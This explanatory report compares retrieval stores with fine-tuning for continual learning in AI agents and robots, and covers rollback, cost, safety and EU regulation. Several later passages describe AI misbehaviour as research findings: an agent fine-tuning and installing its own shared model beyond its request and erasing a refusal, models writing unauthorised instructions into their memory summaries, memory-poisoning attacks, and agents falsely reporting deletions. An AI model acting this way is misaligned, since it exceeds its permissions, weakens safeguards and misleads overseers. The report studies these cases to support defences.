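Finally, the versions being compared should differ in only one respect. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) compares a controller for agent memory with many existing memory systems, but only the comparison of G-Memory with and without the controller keeps the storage design fixed. The paper also notes that its versions of the other systems are adaptations that may not match the originals, so a well-known system's low score in another team's table is weak evidence against it.

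### ExpRAG: stored episodes against LoRA training

Ferraz and colleagues compared the two routes on ALFWorld, the text game of household chores. Their retrieval method, ExpRAG, gives the model complete records of past episodes:

1. A hand-written expert program attempts the 3,553 training chores, and the software stores every episode. About 2,800 of them succeeded.
2. When the agent starts a new chore, the software finds the stored episodes with the most similar task descriptions.
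3. It adds up to four of them to the model's instructions, with every observation and command, and marks which ones succeeded.
4. The agent works through the chore with these examples in view.

The training method fine-tuned the same model with LoRA on the successful episodes. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on 134 chores in rooms that were not in the training data.

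| Agent | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Frozen model without help | 29.9% |
| Frozen model with retrieved episodes | 83.6% |
| Model after LoRA training | 94.1% |
| Hand-written expert program | 89.6% |

Training and retrieval used the same episodes, and training scored about 10 points higher. The trained model also outperformed the program that supplied its training examples. However, all six types of chore had appeared in training, so the experiment tested how well the model handled new rooms more than whether it could perform new skills.

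The 29.9 per cent starting score may be too high. Ferraz and colleagues suspect that Qwen 2.5-7B's original training included ALFWorld or something very similar, because a closely related version built for longer inputs scored only 5.2 per cent without help. That version reached 81.3 per cent with retrieval, so the large gain doesn't depend on the model with the suspect training data.

Searching again at every step, as robot systems usually do, had mixed results. Ferraz and colleagues tested it with a frozen Ministral 3-8B model, four retrieved episodes and a store covering all six types of chore. Success rose from 63.5 to 70.6 per cent on three of the types but fell from 65.0 to 55.7 per cent on the other three, which were harder. They suggest that replacing the examples midway removes the ones that earlier actions were based on. In the experiments below, they searched only once, at the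 start.

#### Types of chore missing from training

For a harder test, the team trained agents on only three types of chore: moving an object, cleaning one and putting it away, and examining one under a lamp. It then tested them on heating an object, cooling one, and putting away two of the same kind. The store contained expert episodes of these new types, and the software retrieved two for each attempt.

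In the table, "retrieval added later" means the agent trained without retrieved episodes but received them in the test. "Trained with retrieval" means its input included retrieved episodes during both training and testing, which Ferraz and colleagues call ExpRAG-LoRA. The figures are success rates in per cent on 61 chores of the new types.

| Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Retrieval added later | Trained with retrieval |
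|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, long input | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |

After ordinary training, Ministral scored 98.6 per cent on the familiar types but only 34.4 per cent on the new ones. Training with retrieval avoided most of that drop, and the model still scored 97.3 per cent on the familiar types.

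Gemma's results are the clearest evidence that a model can learn to use examples. Retrieved episodes hardly helped Gemma before training or after ordinary training. After training with retrieved episodes on the three old types, it could follow episodes of types it had never trained on.

On ScienceWorld, the science-themed text game, the pattern was similar but weaker, and Gemma didn't improve. Ministral succeeded in 18.8 per cent of attempts at new kinds of task with retrieval only, 15.6 with training only, 28.1 with retrieval added after training and 42.2 when trained with retrieval. There were only 64 test tasks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the last two versions runs from 0 to 28 percentage points.

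The training-only agent had no access to any episode of heating, cooling or handling two objects, while the other three could look them up. No version trained directly on the episodes of the new types. The low scores for training alone therefore show how an agent performs before developers retrain it on new recordings. They are weak evidence that storing those recordings for retrieval works better than training on them. When training covered all six types, it beat retrieval. The agents trained only once, so these experiments don't measure how much a second update would make them forget.

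#### Sparse, wrong and failed examples

The store here held 1,805 expert episodes, but a company will rarely have that many for a task it is just starting. Ferraz and colleagues therefore changed the store's contents without retraining the agents. The table below shows Ministral's success rates on the new types of chore. The rates are averaged over three new runs, so the first row differs slightly from the previous table.

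| Contents of the store | Retrieval only | Retrieval added later | Trained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expert episodes of the new types | 44.3 | 68.3 | 91.8 |
| Five expert episodes per new type | 36.1 | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Episodes by a larger language model | 44.3 | 65.6 | 90.2 |
| Expert episodes of the old types only | 8.7 | 29.5 | 41.5 |
| The agent's own failed attempts | 0.0 | 31.1 | 60.7 |
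| Nothing | 0.0 | 31.1 | 30.6 |

Fifteen relevant episodes helped far more than 1,748 episodes of the wrong types. Relevant episodes from the larger model worked almost as well as those from an expert program.

All 61 first attempts had failed, but surprisingly, the agent trained with retrieval solved about twice as many chores with records of those attempts as with an empty store. The records may have helped because they still contain where things are in the room and which commands the game rejects, though Ferraz and colleagues did not test this. The benefit did not carry over to ScienceWorld, where adding the agent's own attempts to a store of good episodes lowered success from 47.9 to 29.7 per cent.

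Training with retrieval can also make an agent depend on its store. When the store was empty, the agent trained this way succeeded in 3.1 per cent of attempts on ScienceWorld, compared with 14.6 per cent for the agent given ordinary training. Developers who use this method should test the agent with retrieval switched off.

### HaMo: store first, train later

In ExpRAG, the agent trains once and its store stays fixed. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (Bi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes HaMo, a system that updates both the model and the store as new tasks arrive. HaMo stores every new experience immediately and later trains the model on some of them.

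#### Experience cards

For each expert episode, a language model outlines the solution. The software combines this outline with the task description and the agent's first observation to make an experience card, which the agent can retrieve immediately.

Bi and colleagues give an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent had to buy caramel-flavoured, chocolate-coated wafers in a 4.41-ounce size for less than $60. The frozen model, with no store to retrieve from, bought hazelnut wafers and scored 25 out of 100. HaMo retrieved a card with an instruction to check the product against the current request. It then looked at the available flavours, tried to select caramel and scored 100. HaMo's trained weights may also have helped, so this one purchase doesn't show how much the card contributed.

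#### Choosing episodes for training

Many episodes contain much the same lesson, so HaMo trains on a selection of them. It finds the three closest matches for every new card, then looks for a small set of cards that together would help with as many tasks as possible.

Suppose card A closely matches tasks 1 to 4, card B matches tasks 1 to 3, and card C matches tasks 5 and 6. The software picks A first because it covers the most tasks. It then picks C, although B covers more tasks, because A already covers all of B's. It stops when more cards would add much less new coverage. The cards it leaves out stay in the store, but their episodes don't go into this round of training.

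#### Training with cards in view

HaMo then trains on the selected episodes together with replayed episodes from earlier stages. Its loss for one episode is

loss = −Σₖ log π(aₖ | g, o₀, hₖ, E)

Here aₖ is the expert's action at step k, g is the task, o₀ is the first observation, hₖ is everything that has happened so far and E is the retrieved experience. Without E, this would be ordinary behaviour cloning. Including E trains the model to turn an outline into specific commands, much as ExpRAG-LoRA trains a model to follow complete episodes. HaMo keeps a single LoRA module and continues training it at every stage.

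#### Three domains in a row

Bi and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to play ScienceWorld, then ALFWorld, then WebShop. The table gives scores out of 100. Some scores for the two frozen versions are calculated from the gains the paper reports.

| Version | ScienceWorld after its own stage | ScienceWorld at the end | ALFWorld after its own stage | ALFWorld at the end | WebShop at the end |
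|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no store | – | 37.55 | – | 44.53 | 45.68 |
| Retrieval only | – | 39.41 | – | 47.08 | 43.42 |
| Training only | 53.98 | 24.57 | 73.72 | 69.34 | 58.74 |
| HaMo | 52.43 | 52.43 | 70.08 | 66.79 | 59.64 |

Training alone taught the model each game, but its ScienceWorld score later fell by more than half, ending below the untrained model's score. The entire drop happened during the ALFWorld stage, which brought the score down to 22.18, and the score rose slightly during the WebShop stage. Backward transfer (BWT) was −16.9 for training alone and −1.6 for HaMo. Retrieval alone raised two scores by 2 to 3 points and lowered the third by about 2.

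HaMo's advantage was in retention. Training alone finished slightly ahead of it on ALFWorld and almost level on WebShop. HaMo also forgot more when it instead learned WebShop first, then ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, with its ScienceWorld score falling from 55.19 to 47.42 in the last stage. The agents chose their actions partly at random, and Bi and colleagues leave repeated runs to future work, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

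The training-only version lacked both the store and replay, as Bi and colleagues acknowledge. Replay alone removed most forgetting in several of the robot experiments, so it may account for much of the final 28-point gap on ScienceWorld. The experiment supports combining training, replay and the store, but it doesn't show how much retrieval added.

Two more versions would help separate the effects of replay and the store, one trained with replay but no store and the other with the store but no replay. If the first also finished near 52, retrieval would have contributed little to retention. The comparison with retrieval alone can't show how much retrieval contributed, because that model had never been trained to use cards.

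#### Deleting cards after training

HaMo can optionally delete a card after the model has trained on its episode, which would keep the store small. Bi and colleagues switched this option off in all their experiments, so it is unknown whether the weights alone would preserve the skill.

A model that always trains with a card in view may learn to follow cards without learning the procedure. The empty-store test in ExpRAG can't show whether this happens, because it used types of chore that the model had never trained on. Developers could find out by deleting the cards for some of the training tasks and testing the model on those tasks again.

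Self-distillation looks better suited to moving knowledge out of a store, because the student practises without the expert's answer, as it will have to do once the card is removed. Nobody has tested this combination in HaMo.

### Why retrieval alone helped in one study and hardly at all in the other

Retrieval raised a frozen model's success rate on ALFWorld by 54 points in ExpRAG and by less than 3 points in HaMo. Both systems retrieved expert experience at the start of a task, but they differed in what they stored, which models they used and how they presented the retrieved experience. No experiment has changed these differences one at a time, but some explanations for the gap can be checked against the published results.

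Differences in scoring are not the main reason the two papers' results differ. Both papers report success rates on ALFWorld. On ScienceWorld, HaMo's scores include partial credit, while ExpRAG's main figures count only complete successes. But Ferraz and colleagues also calculated partial credit for the new kinds of task, and by that measure retrieval raised the frozen Ministral model's score from 0.15 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. HaMo's cards raised the frozen model's ScienceWorld score by less than 2 points out of 100.

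In a separate experiment, Bi and colleagues used only ScienceWorld and added its training data in four parts. The frozen model averaged about 38.3 over the four stages with cards and 37.55 without them, so cards from other games did not cause the weak result either.

The benefit of retrieval can depend heavily on the model. With the best retrieval settings in ExpRAG, ALFWorld success rose by 76 points for the long-input version of Qwen 2.5-7B but by only 12 for Llama 3.2-3B. Ferraz and colleagues did not test Qwen3-8B, so the idea that it makes poor use of examples is conjecture. Qwen3-8B also started from a higher ALFWorld score than most other models, which left less room for improvement. That can explain only part of the gap, since Qwen 2.5-7B started at 29.9 per cent and still improved greatly.

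The format of the retrieved episodes had an even larger effect in one test. Ferraz and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-7B four episodes, and it succeeded in 83.6 per cent of attempts when they were in JSON, a structured data format, but in 1.5 per cent when they were in plain text. Ministral was much less sensitive to format, succeeding in 64.2 per cent of attempts with JSON and 48.5 per cent with plain text. A poorly suited format could therefore hide nearly all the benefit of retrieval, but nobody has tested whether this happened in HaMo.

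The difference in what the systems store seems the most likely explanation, though it is also untested. A complete episode contains the exact commands the game accepts, which a frozen model can copy with small changes. An outline might include heating the egg before putting it on the table but omit how to find and operate the microwave. Training gives the model practice at filling in those steps, which would explain why HaMo did well with the same kind of cards that hardly helped the frozen model. Researchers could test this by giving the frozen Qwen3-8B model full episodes instead of cards and leaving everything else unchanged.

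### What a full test of combinations can reveal

Experiments on training methods alone show why it matters to test ingredients both separately and together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, trained a language model with 4 billion weights on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. They tested all 16 combinations of four methods:

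- **Generated replay:** the model writes imitations of earlier questions and answers, then trains on them alongside the new ones.
- **Self-distillation on new data:** a frozen copy of the previous model discourages large changes in the outputs.
- **A weight penalty:** as in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), training penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier.
- **Merged LoRA:** after each set, the software adds the LoRA module to the main weights and starts a new one.

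At the end, sequential fine-tuning had kept an average of 1.2 per cent of the answers across three datasets. The best single method kept 8.1 per cent, and all four methods combined kept 34.9 per cent. Nearly every version answered almost all the questions correctly right after learning them, so the differences come mostly from forgetting.

On a dataset of real questions, combining replay and merging gained 46.9 points over sequential fine-tuning, far more than the 13.9 points that their separate gains added up to. Merging did little by itself, which fits the CLARE experiments, where merged LoRA modules failed to prevent forgetting. A method that does little alone can therefore be important in combination. The same could be true of HaMo's cards, so the small effect of retrieval alone doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

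Even the best combinations only delayed forgetting. With sequential fine-tuning, accuracy on a set of questions fell by half after training on one or two more sets. With all four methods, the same drop took 19 to 32 sets, depending on the dataset. All the methods also lowered the model's general performance in mathematics and other subjects.

Zhang and colleagues did not include retrieval, because they wanted to know what the weights could hold. Their test repeated the training questions word for word, so a simple lookup table could have answered nearly all of them. A test that reworded the questions or required applying the answers in new situations would be harder for both training and retrieval.

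Training a model to recall text exactly is difficult even without a long series of updates. *How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained LoRA modules to memorise phone-book entries. With ordinary fine-tuning at rank 64, Qwen3-8B recalled every entry exactly, but Llama 3.1-8B recalled only 59.3 per cent. At rank 1, both recalled less than 3 per cent. One wrong token can also cause errors in everything the model writes after it. A retrieval store returns the original wording whenever the search finds the right entry, so names, numbers and addresses are a poor test of whether training can teach a skill.

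### The comparison on robots

RICL and GEN-1.5, two of the robot systems that can follow demonstrations in their input, come closest to a direct comparison on physical tasks, but neither comparison is conclusive. RICL's averages for retrieval and fine-tuning are nearly equal, but comparing them is unreliable because they probably cover different tasks. GEN-1.5's fine-tuned version had far more data than its frozen one.

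RICL did best when it combined fine-tuning with retrieval. Similarly, in ExpRAG, agents trained to use retrieved episodes did best on new types of chore. This agreement is encouraging because the systems are so different. One important difference between the tests is that RICL fine-tuned on the new tasks themselves, while ExpRAG-LoRA trained only on old ones.

A cleaner robot experiment would start with one policy that can already follow retrieved demonstrations. Researchers would fine-tune one copy on a set of new demonstrations and let a frozen copy retrieve from the same set. They would test both copies on the same new tasks, old tasks and altered scenes. A third copy, both fine-tuned and using retrieval, would show whether combining the methods improves results enough to justify doing both.

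The table sets out what each comparison held equal, what it left unequal or untested, and what it found.

| Comparison | Held equal | Unequal or missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraz and colleagues, familiar types of chore | Base model, source of episodes, test chores | Computing cost; training used only successful episodes | Retrieval 83.6%, training 94.1% |
| Ferraz and colleagues, new types of chore | Base model, test chores | Only the retrieval versions had episodes of the new types | Retrieval 4.9–70.5%, training 1.6–34.4%, trained with retrieval 73.8–91.8% |
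| Bi and colleagues, three domains in a row | Base model, order of domains, tests | Training alone lacked both replay and the store | Final ScienceWorld score: retrieval 39.41, training 24.57, HaMo 52.43 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 100 sets of questions | Base model, data, order, all combinations of four methods | No version with retrieval | Sequential fine-tuning kept 1.2%, all four methods together 34.9% |
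| RICL, real robot arm | Original robot model, demonstrations | Frozen and fine-tuned scores probably cover different tasks | Retrieval 31.25%, fine-tuning 31.67%, both together 61.67% |
| GEN-1.5, robot tasks | Base model | Five minutes of data against one hand-picked demonstration | Frozen 59%, fine-tuned 83% |

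## Cost, testing, reversal and safety when updates reach users

Before a company releases an update, it has to find out what else the update changes, what it will cost and how to undo it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 kitchen robots, and a popular new dishwasher has a catch that the robot must press before the rack slides out. Staff record demonstrations of the movement. The robots' policy can already follow retrieved demonstrations, so the company can either train the policy on the recordings or add them to a store that all the robots search.

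### Releasing new weights

Learning to open the dishwasher could make the robots worse at wiping tables, so a careful release has four steps:

1. Developers save the current version and train a copy of it on the new recordings, usually mixed with old ones.
2. They test the copy on the dishwasher, on old skills and on safety behaviour, such as stopping when a person reaches in.
3. They install it on part of the fleet, perhaps 50 robots, and compare those robots with the rest.
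4. If the trial goes well, they install it everywhere. Otherwise, they restore the saved version.

Testing old skills properly takes many more attempts than most robot papers report. If a robot's failure rate is f, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. A robot that fails 26 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. If each attempt takes a minute, that is five hours per skill, or 100 hours for 20 skills.

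The trial on part of the fleet can catch rarer faults. If each of the 50 robots does 40 jobs a day, the trial covers 2,000 jobs a day, and a fault that occurs once in 1,000 jobs has an 86 per cent chance of appearing at least once on the first day. Someone still has to notice the fault, and the 50 kitchens have to resemble the other 950 for the results to apply to the whole fleet.

To reverse an update, developers need a saved version of the old weights and everything they depend on, such as the scale that converts the policy's outputs into joint movements. Restoring the weights doesn't repair damage the robot has already done, such as a broken plate. Developers also have to keep recordings of the faulty behaviour out of the next round of training.

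A faulty update is harder to reverse once later updates build on it. If the dishwasher update was the third of five, going back to the second version also removes the fourth and fifth updates. Physical Intelligence's RECAP avoids this problem because each round starts from the pretrained model. Separate adapters, as in CLARE, are easier to remove, unless a later task reuses the same adapter.

### Releasing a store update

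Adding the recordings to the store leaves the weights alone, so developers can concentrate on the situations in which the search now returns something different. They need to check:

- **The new item:** whether the recording shows the right task, works on this robot and comes from a trusted source.
- **What it displaces:** if the software gives the policy four stored moments at a time, each new one pushes out an old one.
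- **When it appears:** a dishwasher recording should not turn up when the robot is opening an oven.

Software can do much of this checking by repeating old searches. Suppose the company has logs from 10,000 past jobs and runs their searches again with the new recordings in the store. In 9,400 jobs, the results are identical, so the frozen policy would receive the same input and the update would not change its behaviour. The other 600 need a real test. If only 150 of them involve dishwashers, the searches are also retrieving the recordings in 450 jobs where nobody intended them to be used.

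After a retrieval update, testers can use logs to find the past jobs whose search results would change and test only those. They can't narrow the tests this way for new weights, because every job uses them. The logs also cover only past situations. Once a different search result makes the robot move differently, its camera images no longer match the log, and testers have to run the rest of the job.

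A small change to the store can still affect behaviour widely, because all 1,000 robots search the same store. For example, a new recording that starts with the arm at rest above a worktop may match the opening moments of almost every job. Changing the search settings can have an even wider effect. Giving image similarity more weight can change the results for every task.

Routine condensing can also remove important entries. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey (Du, 2026), gives the example of an agent that summarises its history several times in a week. An instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first summary but disappears by the third. Developers should therefore test an automatic clean-up as they would a new entry, and try large changes to the store on part of the fleet first.

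Reversing an update is usually quicker with retrieval than with retrained weights. The company can hide the faulty recording and keep everything it added later, as long as no later entry relies on that recording.

### When training pays for itself

Whether training or retrieval uses less compute depends on how often the robots use the new skill. Park and colleagues cite 24 GPU-hours, or 86,400 GPU-seconds, for fine-tuning a world action model. If retrieval added 2 GPU-seconds per episode, an invented figure, it would use as much compute as training after 43,200 episodes. If each robot loads one dishwasher a day, a fleet of about 1,000 robots would reach that total in about six weeks, while a single robot would take 118 years.

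Computing is only part of the cost. The following figures are also invented:

- A GPU costs $3 an hour and a technician $40.
- Training needs five hours of demonstrations and 100 hours of testing.
- Retrieval needs one hour of demonstrations and ten hours of testing.

Training then has $3,832 more in one-off costs than retrieval ($72 for computing, $160 for demonstrations and $3,600 for testing). Retrieval's 2 GPU-seconds cost about $0.0017 per episode, so training takes about 2.3 million episodes to pay for itself.

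Delay during each episode has the opposite effect. RICL took about a third longer than the original model to carry out a task, which adds 20 seconds to a one-minute episode. If the robot's time is worth $6 an hour, the delay costs 3.3 cents, or 20 times as much as the computing.

| Costs included | Extra one-off cost of training | Extra cost of retrieval per episode | Episodes until training pays for itself | Time for 1,000 robots |
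|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $72 | $0.0017 | 43,200 | 6 weeks |
| Also demonstrations and testing | $3,832 | $0.0017 | 2.3 million | 6.3 years |
| Also slower robots | $3,832 | $0.035 | 109,000 | 3.6 months |

Storage hardly matters at this scale. Ten recordings of about 9 megabytes each take up about 90 megabytes on a robot, and a saved version of a policy with 2.7 billion weights takes up 5.4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

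Reliability can matter more than any of these costs. If a technician spends three minutes on each failure, at a cost of $2, one extra failure per 100 episodes adds 2 cents per episode. The time before release also matters, because customers have to load 6,000 dishwashers themselves if training and testing take six days longer than a store update.

The calculation assumes that training lets the company switch retrieval off. If the robots already use retrieval for other tasks, a few more recordings add almost nothing to the cost of each search, and training may never pay for itself. Training looks better if the company combines ten new skills in one release, because it tests the old skills only once. But a fault is then harder to trace, and restoring the earlier version removes all ten skills.

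### Safety behaviour lost in training

Tests of ordinary skills can miss a loss of safety behaviour. A language model learns through training to refuse dangerous requests, and the weights behind those refusals are not separate from the rest. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that later training could therefore erase refusals along with other abilities.

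The essay gives the example of a coding assistant that learns continuously from its users. People who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so a model trained to satisfy them could learn to give in whenever someone objects. The results of safety tests run before its release would then no longer reflect how it behaves.

Experiments by the security company Irregular show that ordinary fine-tuning can have this effect. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a coding agent that had to maintain an application. The agent and the application used the same model, which had downloadable weights. The application translated plain-language requests into an invented query language, and at first it got every test query wrong.

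The researchers asked the agent to fix the application but didn't mention training. The agent had access to the model's weights and training tools, and could install a new version. It fine-tuned the shared model and replaced the old version with the result.

In these experiments, fine-tuning removed a refusal the model had learned earlier. The change affected every service and agent that used the model, including future copies of the coding agent. This is direct evidence that a routine repair can remove safety behaviour, but the experiments did not measure how often this happens in commercial systems. Agents were less likely to propose fine-tuning when the application's own code offered a clear fix, and they sometimes failed to complete the update.

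Irregular recommends controlling both whether an agent may change the model and how the new version gets approved. An agent with permission to train a model doesn't also need permission to install it. Whoever approves the new version should rerun the refusal tests, even if the update has nothing to do with safety.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before it must be retested. Such limits need a reliable measure of drift, but even Kullback–Leibler divergence predicts forgetting only loosely in large models. Another suggestion is to keep safety behaviour in components that don't learn during use. For the kitchen robots, a separate frozen network could stop the arm when a person comes near, so dishwasher training could not weaken that safeguard.

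### Malicious entries in an agent's memory

Retrieval leaves the model's refusal behavior intact, but harmful text can enter the store. An agent may read a web page or document that contains false information or hidden instructions. The effect normally ends with the session, but if the agent saves the material, it can retrieve it in later sessions and treat it as trusted experience.

Faizan calls this memory poisoning in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an analysis for the security company Forcepoint. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports that Forcepoint found that a false entry, such as a fake supplier or support contact, could come back as fact months later.

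Live in the Future's *Your AI Agent Remembers a Lie It Was Told 3 Months Ago* reports that malicious entries planted in an agent's memory later took effect in 50 per cent of University of Virginia tests with Google's Gemini-3-Flash. This is a second-hand report on one model, so it is weak evidence of the risk for other agents.

A model can also write harmful entries without an outside attacker. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. During reinforcement learning, models wrote summaries of long tasks so they could continue after their input was cleared. In one training run of an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries containing unauthorised instructions, at least one of which changed later behaviour. Screening only web pages and other outside text would have missed these summaries.

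Xu and colleagues point out that an attack can carry over between sessions when untrusted material can enter the store directly. A company can prevent this by holding new entries until a person or separate program approves them. It can also record where each entry came from and enforce important limits outside the model. For example, a payment tool can reject any refund larger than the original purchase, regardless of the agent's notes. This check would also stop overpayments caused by an outdated note.

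False records can enter the data used for continual training as well as a retrieval store. A company should check its agents' stored experience before training on it, because false entries are much easier to remove from a store than from a model's weights.

### Auditing, correction and deletion

When a robot with an external store of recordings breaks a plate, staff can check its logs to see which recordings the policy received just before. This narrows the search for a cause but doesn't prove that any of them caused the accident. Testers can check by repeating the situation without the suspect recording. If that recording was the cause, staff can correct or remove it and rerun the affected searches.

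When an update changes a model's weights, developers can't look up which examples led to a particular action, because thousands of examples changed the same weights. They can compare versions to find which update introduced a fault, but that may not identify the recording responsible. Correcting the fault then requires more training and another round of tests to check that old skills still work.

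Deletion is more demanding than correction. Suppose a household withdraws its consent for the company to keep a recording of its kitchen. The company has to look for:

- the original recording, its backups and copies on individual robots
- search indexes and saved results computed from it
- summaries, lessons and skills derived from it
- replay buffers and other training sets that include it
- models already trained on it

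If the software records the source of each stored item, it can trace most of the material derived from a recording. Without those links, a summary may still contain a private detail after the recording has been deleted.

Staff also need to check the data directly to confirm that the deletion worked, rather than rely on the agent's report. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that reported deleting confidential information while the underlying data remained accessible.

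The recording is hardest to remove from models already trained on it. In Irregular's experiments, a fine-tuned model could reproduce sensitive information even without access to the original source. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts deleting a harmful document with repairing the weights, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Xu and colleagues also list unlearning, or removing the influence of particular training data, among the limitations of storing experience in weights.

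The dependable method is to return to the last version trained without the recording and repeat the later updates without it. If the recording first appeared in the third of ten updates, the company has to redo eight. At 24 GPU-hours each, that takes 192 GPU-hours plus testing. The company can do this only if it kept the earlier version and the rest of the data.

### EU rules on planned and unplanned changes

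The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk category includes certain uses, such as assessing job applicants, and safety components in some regulated products. A provider must show that its high-risk system meets the requirements, through a process called conformity assessment.

Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with the same user. Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are exempt if the provider planned them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

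According to *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, the original assessment must also have covered these changes. For example, a medical-device maker might plan for its software to adjust an alarm threshold within fixed limits, and test the whole range in advance. A general plan to retrain the model whenever new data arrive would be much harder to assess beforehand.

Neither passage distinguishes weights from an external store. The test in Recital 128 is whether a change may affect the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, so a store update could also count as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, lists as one case adding agentic capabilities to a general-purpose system, which need not involve retraining.

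#### The dates after the 2026 amendments

In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, as ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* notes. These are the main dates for systems that change after sale:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
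| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk uses, such as assessing job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products; AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant AI Act date are exempt until their design changes significantly, after which they must comply in full. Until then, the provider can sell more units of the same model without meeting the new requirements. The amended article doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change, so an update could end the exemption.

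#### Safety functions in machinery

The Machinery Regulation, which covers robots, replaces an older directive in January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*). According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess six categories of product. This requirement covers safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machinery with such safety functions built in.

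The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A narrow reading would cover only systems that keep learning after sale. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for a broader one that also covers models whose weights no longer change, because their behaviour still comes from machine learning. Under the broader reading, a robot maker could not avoid outside assessment by freezing the weights. Intertek has a commercial interest in this interpretation, but robot makers can't safely ignore that reading while the term remains undefined.

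The rule covers only safety functions. Under the amended AI Act, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended solely for automation or convenience doesn't qualify. The kitchen robots' dishwasher skill probably wouldn't qualify, but a network that stops the arm near a person would. If one policy does both, retraining it for the dishwasher also changes the safety function.

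The 2026 amendments also removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will include risk management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show compliance.

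Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that this leaves workers' protections uncertain. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They also argue that standards can't create protections that the law does not guarantee. The gap is only partial, because outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions still begins in January 2027. But the AI-specific logging requirements that could help investigators in a case like the forklift's may not apply until August 2028.

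The amendments list the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery requirements must reflect, but not Article 43. The Commission therefore doesn't have to carry over that article's exception for changes planned in advance, so it is unclear whether regular updates to a robot's safety functions will benefit from it.
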